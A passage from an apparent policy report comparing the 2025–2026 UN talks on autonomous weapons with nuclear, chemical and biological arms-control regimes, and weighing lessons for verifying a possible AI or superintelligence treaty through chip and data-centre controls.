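The expert group came close to that position. Its December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", while its final report of September 2026 refers to "control and human judgement", which people can exercise directly or indirectly, according to Italy's statement to the Review Conference's preparatory meeting. The new word order could matter because a state might argue that a machine can supply the control, which is why Human Rights Watch (2026) had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Greece preferred the earlier wording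 but accepted the change because the text makes clear that people exercise the control, according to another UN transcript. Türkiye said for the record that the words do not require constant direct control and create no new legal standard. The organisers of a side event at the September session described the trend as a retreat from "meaningful", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

Other parts of the text also became weaker between December and September:

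| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Making and stockpiling unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" from it, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | Paragraph removed |
| Design and development | Developers must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
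| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | Reference removed |

According to a transcript of the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing because some states would not accept "shall", which is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties states already had. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) attributes the weaker text to states including Russia and the United States, but still considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Without the words on design and development, the text applies mainly to armies that use a weapon and much less to the companies that build it.

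### The votes in New York

Supporters have also gone to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions pass by majority but do not bind states. The table shows votes in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

| Year | In favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiations" |
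| 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The 2025 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, and the 2026 figure from an ICRC statement. Support has hardly changed even though the requests have become more demanding. Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third. The main objection, which appears in a UN record of the 2023 debate, was that the resolution was meant to undermine the expert group in Geneva.

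### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that states negotiate a binding treaty within a year. More than 100 states wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

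The conference's Swiss president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations refused the word "negotiate". The parties instead asked the experts "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument within two years. The experts can recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, so the parties will dispute its legal force again in 2028.

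Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had merely agreed to talk for a 14th year.

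Both assessments are fair. The parties had never before agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons. But diplomats told InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. The new mandate leaves Russia free to do this again.

### What the main parties want

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that people should control these weapons, but wants each state to decide how. It also argues that autonomous weapons can help armies comply with the law.

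The United States praised the agreed definition and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies. It proposed more meeting days, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could produce useful common standards, but a government that did not want a treaty could also use them to delay one.

China supports continuing to develop rules within the convention and wanted a new mandate acceptable to everyone. Its 2018 position paper had described the weapons of concern very narrowly, as lethal, indiscriminate weapons that act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, and learn to do things people did not expect. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban limited to such weapons would barely restrict China.

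The Stop Killer Robots campaign wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Many governments now favour starting negotiations, though not all of them support every demand of the campaign. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. By September 2026 there were 76, according to Human Rights Watch, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 make up 55 per cent of the parties, which is enough to win a simple majority vote but not to reach consensus.

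Supporters could therefore negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. Supporters could also use the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote in 2013, days after three states blocked consensus on it. A treaty made in either way could have much stronger terms, but it would not bind countries that didn't join.

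### Anderson and Waxman's case against a ban

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made the best-known argument against a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They expected autonomy to arrive in small steps. An aircraft would first steer itself, then warn its pilot of a missile, then fire back because the pilot is too slow. No step would look like the moment a machine takes over, so a treaty would have to draw an arbitrary line.

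Anderson and Waxman also doubted that states would obey a ban. Autonomy is valuable when events move too fast for people, and a country that fears its rival's autonomous weapons has a reason to build its own. Since outsiders cannot easily detect cheating, a ban would mainly restrain governments that obey the law. They also argued that a ban could lead to more deaths, because machines do not panic or take revenge, and their sensors might one day distinguish combatants from civilians better than a frightened young soldier can. They proposed that states instead develop shared standards gradually, starting with their own weapons reviews and the existing laws of war.

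Supporters of a treaty have good replies to parts of this argument. Legislators often draw somewhat arbitrary lines through gradual change, as they do with speed limits. Shared standards need such lines too, so the argument from small steps also counts against the critics' own proposal. The two-tier approach partly answers the humanitarian objection, because it would allow a system that shoots down missiles or, under suitable limits, hunts tanks. An army can also use better sensors to advise a soldier without letting the machine decide.

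Human Rights Watch and others add that a machine cannot be held responsible for a war crime, and that its commander may not have foreseen what it would do. Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that commanders remain responsible for choosing to use them, and the December draft also says this. But if a commander used a system properly and it still killed civilians, a prosecutor might find that nobody was guilty.

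The prediction about states has held up so far, since the major military powers still refuse a binding treaty. The September 2026 report mostly spells out how existing law applies, so it looks closer to what Anderson and Waxman recommended than to what the campaigners wanted. But critics of Anderson and Waxman can point out that gradual standards have not stopped the weapons from spreading, and that 13 years of this approach have produced only a non-binding text.

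### Why compliance is hard to check

Verification is difficult because autonomy depends mostly on software. The American Patriot air defence system, for example, has an automatic mode and a mode in which the crew approves each launch. The radar, launcher and missiles are the same in both, so an inspector could not tell from them which mode the crew would use in battle. A state could also show inspectors a drone that requires human approval to fire, then remove that requirement with a software update the next day.

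Inspectors would learn more from a weapon's code, but armies guard it closely, partly because an enemy who read it could learn how to deceive the weapon. Türkiye said in September that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. The December draft left each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents.

Battlefield evidence is also limited. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack. Wreckage may show that a drone carried a chip capable of recognising targets, but not whether an operator was watching the screen.

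The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each state would keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's decision, and lodge a digital fingerprint of it. If someone later alleged a violation, investigators could ask for the record and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had altered it. Until then, military secrets would stay protected. The scheme would work badly if a state denied making the attack or claimed to have lost the data.

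Even a genuine record would prove only that somebody had approved the strike. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. The Israeli army denied that it let a machine choose whom to attack and said that analysts checked each target independently. Such a system would probably fall outside the Geneva definition, because a person approves every strike. The British superintelligence bill discounts "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement in its list of skills. A weapons treaty might need a similar rule, and investigators would then have to judge how carefully an officer had considered each target.

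### How recent wars have changed the talks

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their operators. A drone that can finish an attack by itself still works when the link fails, so jamming gives both armies a reason to use the feature that a treaty would restrict. Autonomous functions also let one person launch more drones than they could steer.

Diplomats met in November 2026 amid concern about autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. The ICRC and the campaigners think these conflicts make a treaty more urgent, because armies will be less willing to give up a weapon once they depend on it. Military powers can instead refuse to limit a technology while they are still learning what it can do. Because armies are secretive about how they use these weapons, it is hard to test either side's claims about civilian deaths.

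Ukraine is at war and relies heavily on drones, yet it was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). A protocol that permitted attacks on tanks and required limits on time and area might not hinder Ukraine much. But the war has also led Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which fear a Russian attack, to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. States that sign a protocol on autonomous weapons might not stay in it either.

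## Nuclear weapons and the control of scarce material

Inspectors can weigh the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs, but they have little to count in autonomous weapons, which depend mostly on software. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that bomb-makers need. Enrichment raises that share to about 4 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for a bomb. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, from which a state must separate it chemically. Both routes require large, expensive plants, so governments have tried since 1946 to control the bomb by controlling the material. Many people who want an AI treaty hope to control AI in the same way, by controlling AI chips.

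### The Baruch Plan

The first American proposal would have given an international body ownership of the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Bernard Baruch, the US representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented it on 14 June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could still run research reactors and, to some extent, produce power under licence.

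International ownership would have made inspection easier. When countries may legally run enrichment plants, inspectors have to find out what each plant is doing with its uranium. If only the Authority may run them, any other plant is already a violation, or in Baruch's words "an unambiguous danger signal". Similarly, if only an international body were allowed to operate large AI training clusters, an inspector who found another one could identify a violation without knowing what it was training.

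Baruch also wanted penalties agreed in advance that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left too little time for debate. His demand for automatic punishment went much further than the Acheson-Lilienthal report, the American study behind the plan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing bombs only once the controls and punishments were working.

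Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first prohibit nuclear weapons and then consider how to check compliance, and the veto would stay, according to OSTI's *International Control*, an American official history. Each proposal favoured the country that made it. Baruch's would have put the Soviet nuclear industry under foreign control while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

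The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, without Soviet or Polish support, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union opposed it and could still veto it.

Stalin was close to having his own bomb, which he tested in 1949. The Carnegie Endowment says he was unlikely to accept limits on Soviet sovereignty or a plan that might lock in the American lead, even briefly. One lesson scholars have drawn for AI is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it preserves one country's technological advantage, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works (Hatz, 2025). China could raise this objection to Miotti's plan to use Western influence over chip supplies to enforce a ban.

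But fairer terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. According to Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required much less of governments than Baruch's plan would have. It left nuclear plants under national control and divided its members into two groups.

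The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, keep their arsenals. They promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear energy.

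Many states without the bomb complain that the five have not kept their commitment to pursue disarmament. The world still has about 12,000 warheads, down from roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The treaty's unequal terms also made it acceptable to the countries that already had weapons. One study in Hatz's review argues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. If that is right, a similar AI treaty may have to wait until the United States and China see restraint as being in their own interest.

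A ban on superintelligence would not have to divide states in this way, because none of them has a superintelligent system to keep. In that respect it would be closer to Baruch's plan. But if the treaty collapsed, states with many chips and skilled researchers would be much better placed than the others to build such a system.

### How inspectors check the accounts

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how they work at the sites a government has declared:

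1. The government declares its nuclear facilities, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. Inspectors check that each building matches its declared design.
2. Operators keep accounts of the nuclear material that enters, leaves and stays in each area.
3. Between visits, cameras record what happens in sensitive areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
4. Inspectors count and weigh items, measure their radiation and take samples for analysis. Some visits are scheduled and others come at random times.
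5. If the figures do not match, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access. It can report a serious case to the Security Council.

Suppose a store begins the month with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should then hold 110 kg. If inspectors find only 109.2 kg, 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, either because somebody took it or because the measurements were slightly wrong.

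Inspectors can detect theft without measuring everything precisely. They make quick, rough checks of many containers to catch a large theft from a few, and precise checks of a random sample to catch small thefts from many. If someone has taken a little from 20 out of 100 containers, an inspector who measures ten at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. The agency aims for a detection rate of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

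Inspectors come more often when a state could turn the material into a weapon more quickly. They aim to detect a diversion within a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, within three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and within a year for low-enriched uranium, according to a glossary published by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. Baker notes that critics consider these intervals outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster.

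All this is fairly cheap. The agency had a verification budget of about $150 million in 2022 and applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### What counts as enough for a bomb

Inspectors judge whether missing material matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which the agency cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during production. The middle column below follows the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, and the last column converts the uranium figures into total weight.

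| Material | Significant quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 42 kg of uranium at 60 per cent |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1,875 kg of reactor fuel at 4 per cent |

The 0.8 kg missing from the store is a tenth of a significant quantity. That is too little for a bomb, but ten such losses might be enough, so inspectors keep a running total.

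Accounting alone can miss the theft of plutonium from a large plant. If a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A state could take enough for several bombs, and inspectors could not prove it from the accounts. They therefore have to rely heavily on cameras, seals and a close watch on the process.

Critics argue that the quantities are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites a proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth, because a skilled designer needs much less material. That would lower the plutonium figure to 1 kg.

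### Nine nuclear-armed states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

This is a much better outcome than Kennedy feared, but the treaty was not the only reason for it. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Kennedy may also have been too pessimistic. Still, a government is more likely to give up the bomb if it can check that its neighbours have done so too, and safeguards made such checks possible.

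India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so their arsenals are weak evidence of how well inspections work. Iraq and North Korea did join, and their cases show two ways the system can fail.

Inspectors failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme during the 1980s, although they regularly visited its declared facilities and the secret work was sometimes done in other buildings on the same site. They learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The safeguards had concentrated on checking whether declared material was where it should be, so Iraq could pass those checks while leaving its secret plants undeclared.

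Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997. States that accept it must also declare related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges for enrichment. Inspectors can ask to visit many more places at 24 hours' notice and, with some limits, take environmental samples anywhere in the country. Traces of uranium in these samples can reveal past work even if the equipment is gone.

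Baker finds that safeguards that include the Additional Protocol have had no known major failures. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because few attempts to cheat are known and nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed. Baker also concludes that the International Atomic Energy Agency still depends on tips from national intelligence services to find secret sites. Many states have not accepted the protocol, and the agency does not claim that states with only the basic agreement have no hidden facilities.

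In North Korea's case, the main failure was in the response to suspected cheating. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It then suspended its withdrawal and agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

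Other governments therefore had more than ten years' warning. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, and it sets no penalties for violations. The agency can withdraw assistance and suspend a member's privileges, but stronger action is up to individual governments or the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies. The Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after the test.

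### Iran and the loss of inspections

Both kinds of failure have occurred with Iran. An exile group, not the agency, revealed Iran's secret enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. A 2015 agreement then limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent and gave inspectors extensive access, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limits.

Even so, the agency knew a great deal about Iran's declared uranium until June 2025. It estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. This contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports the agency's estimate that the stock would be enough for up to ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Uranium at 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90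 per cent.

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, the United States joined in, and the inspectors lost access. A second war began on 28 February 2026. By November inspectors had been able to visit the Bushehr power station but none of the other main sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they also could not locate 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium. One new enrichment plant has never been inspected. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to arrive, and its exact location remains unconfirmed, according to Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access*.

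None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that the agency's inability to verify the stock is a gap in control, not evidence of diversion. Iran denies wanting a weapon, and Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that he had seen no attempt to rebuild the damaged sites. The agency's board had referred Iran to the Council in September for failing to meet its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years.

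On 15 November Iran refused to readmit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that the agency's request was probably meant to help assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their strikes. The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed findings by the agency.

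Supporters of the strikes can argue that the bombing damaged plants that inspections alone would have left standing. But it also ended the monitoring that governments had used to track the uranium. An AI treaty that let members attack suspected data centres would involve the same trade-off, because a government that expects inspections to lead to bombing has a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

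### The case for treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It says that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb, and cites a correlation of over 95 per cent between compute and benchmark performance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, because both need a hard-to-produce input that governments could regulate.

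The similarities are real. Advanced chips are expensive, developers need thousands of them to train a frontier model, and very few companies can make them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, estimates that about three factories in the world make the chips' main component. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, calls this figure speculative but concludes that inspectors could track everything that leaves those factories. (How governments track chips in practice is a separate subject, covered later with export controls.)

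Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher says one H100, a common AI chip, uses about as much power as an average home, so 50,000 of them use as much as a town. Belfield points to a 960-megawatt Amazon data centre campus next to a nuclear power station and argues that inspectors could monitor either site.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties in verifying rules on large training runs would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. States have revealed the locations of their nuclear plants, and the superpowers even disclosed their missile bases, so states could conceivably disclose their data centres too. But his conclusion depends on methods for checking what chips have done without exposing company secrets, and researchers still had to develop those methods.

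### The case against the comparison

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, rejects comparisons between AI chips and nuclear weapons or material. NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. That April, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likened chips to enriched uranium in his interview *Jensen Huang*. Huang called the analogy "lousy" and said that China could make its own chips. He later argued that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his family, which he would not do with atomic bombs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*.

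Both men have a commercial interest, since Huang sells chips and Amodei competes with Chinese AI companies. Huang's billion also includes chips for video games, which Scher's proposal leaves out. But his broader point is right, because companies buy even the most advanced chips in huge numbers for ordinary work. An undeclared stock of highly enriched uranium is suspicious because the material has few civilian uses, whereas a company with 10,000 chips may be using them to run a search engine.

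Inspectors can also measure how enriched a uranium sample is, whether 4 per cent or 60 per cent, but a chip that has spent a month on forbidden training looks the same as one that has spent it answering customers' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips also give off no radiation, so border guards cannot find smuggled ones with the detectors they use for nuclear material.

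The compute needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, which is why the American bill would have officials adjust its threshold every year. Better bomb designs have reduced the plutonium a weapon needs, but physics sets a minimum. Nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI, so an inspectorate would have to keep lowering its "significant quantity" of chips and track many more owners.

The greatest difference is in what the controlled material produces. Each nuclear weapon needs its own plutonium or uranium, and stealing some leaves a gap in the accounts. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI system behaves, and anybody with access can copy them without removing a single chip, so the accounts would still balance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the files for frontier models can run to terabytes, which may make copying somewhat easier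 to notice. Whoever copies a model also needs chips to run it, though usually far fewer than its developer needed to train it.

Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite such differences, because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. The differences suggest, for example, that AI inspectors would have to work faster than nuclear inspectors. The IAEA tries to report missing plutonium before a state can turn it into a bomb. If inspectors discovered a forbidden AI model only after training, copies could already be in several countries.

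## Chemical and biological weapons bans and dual-use research

Unlike highly enriched uranium, the materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons have many ordinary uses. Waterworks kill germs with chlorine, and drug companies grow bacteria in steel tanks. Governments have nevertheless banned chemical and biological weapons outright. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, took effect in 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which does, took effect in 1997. Both forbid purposes instead of substances, so they are probably the closest precedents for a ban on a dual-use technology like AI.

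### Chlorine in a waterworks and in a shell

The Chemical Weapons Convention had to outlaw poison gas without closing the chemical industry. It uses a general-purpose criterion, which forbids every use of a toxic chemical except for purposes the treaty permits. The treaty text, published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, classes toxic chemicals as weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

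The permitted purposes are:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel
- law enforcement, including riot control

Suppose a waterworks supplies a million people who each use 200 litres a day, and it adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre. It needs 400 kg of chlorine a day and can lawfully keep a 30-day reserve of 12 tonnes. If an army base that treats no water kept 500 tonnes, investigators could conclude from the quantity that the chlorine was not for disinfection, even without knowing what any officer was thinking. An army that fills a shell with chlorine has made a chemical weapon, however small the amount.

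Israel National News' *Syria alleges Israeli strikes disrupting chemical weapons inspections* reports the OPCW's finding that the Syrian air force dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, in an attack that killed 43 people. Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals. A treaty that banned only listed substances would either not have covered the attack or have had to list chlorine, burdening waterworks that use it.

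Lists also give chemists a reason to develop weapons that the lists don't cover. In the 1970s and 1980s Soviet scientists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who worked in the programme and later exposed it, said that one aim was to use ingredients that the treaty then under negotiation would not cover. Members did not add Novichoks to the lists until 2019, a year after an attacker smeared one on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury. The attack still broke the treaty, because poisoning somebody is not a purpose the treaty permits.

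### What chemical companies declare

The treaty's lists, called schedules, tell companies what to report and inspectors where to look. They do not define what is illegal.

| List | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some legitimate uses, not made in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks and of mustard gas |
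| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with significant legitimate uses, made in large commercial quantities | Phosgene, a gas used in the First World War and now in making plastics |

Companies report their work with these chemicals to a national authority, and each government sends the OPCW a declaration every year. Governments must also declare some plants that make unlisted chemicals, because the same equipment might produce weapons. Inspectors visit some of the declared sites and check the plant and its records against the declaration. By the end of August 2025, they had made 4,891 such visits in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025).

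The American Chemical Society describes these visits as cooperative, with inspectors checking what a government has declared. It counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites in 2014. The OPCW's 2027 budget provides for 241 industry inspections, so if the number of sites has not changed much, inspectors would visit the average site about once every 20 years. They visit sites that handle the most dangerous chemicals more often, but a government that wanted to hide a small production line in an ordinary factory would have a fairly good chance of succeeding.

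Chemical companies accepted all this because they had helped to design it. Several hosted trial inspections during the negotiations, and the main American trade association later lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. The companies got rules to protect trade secrets and a chance to distance their industry from poison gas. They also had a commercial motive, because treaty members may not trade Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

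### Challenge inspections

Routine visits can't find a plant that no government has declared, so the treaty also lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of any site, declared or not. The accused government can't refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection.

The United States made the idea central to its 1984 draft treaty, when many diplomats assumed that the Soviet Union would never agree to it. The Soviet Union accepted it in 1987. American officials then began to worry about foreigners searching secret American sites, and by 1991 the United States wanted weaker rules. The result was "managed access", under which the host must let inspectors in but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

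The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land in the country. It can then keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they arrive, although they may watch the exits for much of that time. Inside, it may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers. This is tolerable in a chemical plant, where a reactor is hard to move in four days and leaves traces. At an AI company the computers would hold most of the evidence, and staff could delete a model in minutes. (Under the British superintelligence bill, by contrast, inspectors could run the AI system themselves.)

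No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection by October 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without requesting one. After the Salisbury attack, Britain invited the OPCW to analyse samples taken in England rather than request an inspection in Russia. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection after the Douma attack instead of launching air strikes.

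Governments have reasons to hesitate before demanding an inspection. The accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and an inspection that finds nothing would make a guilty country appear innocent. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. Defenders of the system can argue that the possibility of an inspection deters cheating, and nobody can disprove this, but a government planning to cheat can also see that its rivals have never demanded one.

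### Declared stockpiles and hidden ones

The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of every chemical weapon that its members declared, and few arms treaties have eliminated so much. Eight states had declared stockpiles, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The OPCW (2023) puts the total at 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. This was 11 years after the treaty's final deadline, but inspectors had watched the work throughout.

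Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avoid American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But it kept some of its weapons, and Syrian forces continued to use sarin and chlorine. OPCW investigators have examined 74 alleged attacks in Syria and concluded that chemical weapons were used, or probably used, in 20 of them, Israel National News reports. The Islamic State group also used chemical weapons.

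Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, but they could not search the country freely. The inspection system revealed gaps in Syria's account, but nobody made Syria fill them. In May 2026, more than a year after President Assad fell, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW suspects about 100 more, according to Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs that August. The bombs were empty, but the treaty also bans munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* says that 19 of the 26 questions raised about the original declaration were still unresolved.

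Punishment was also slow. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW that had blamed Syrian forces for attacks. The treaty's members responded in 2018 by voting to let the OPCW identify attackers itself. They could do this over Russia's objections because the treaty allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails. The talks on autonomous weapons have no such rule. The first formal finding against Syria came in 2020, and members took away its voting rights in 2021. They restored those rights in July 2026, after Syria's new government had cooperated.

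Russia is a harder case because it is much more powerful. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, delivered in November 2026, Britain blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, which led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. It also cited the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok-type agent in 2020, and said that Russia had "highly likely" killed him with the toxin epibatidine in 2024. Russia denies using chemical weapons.

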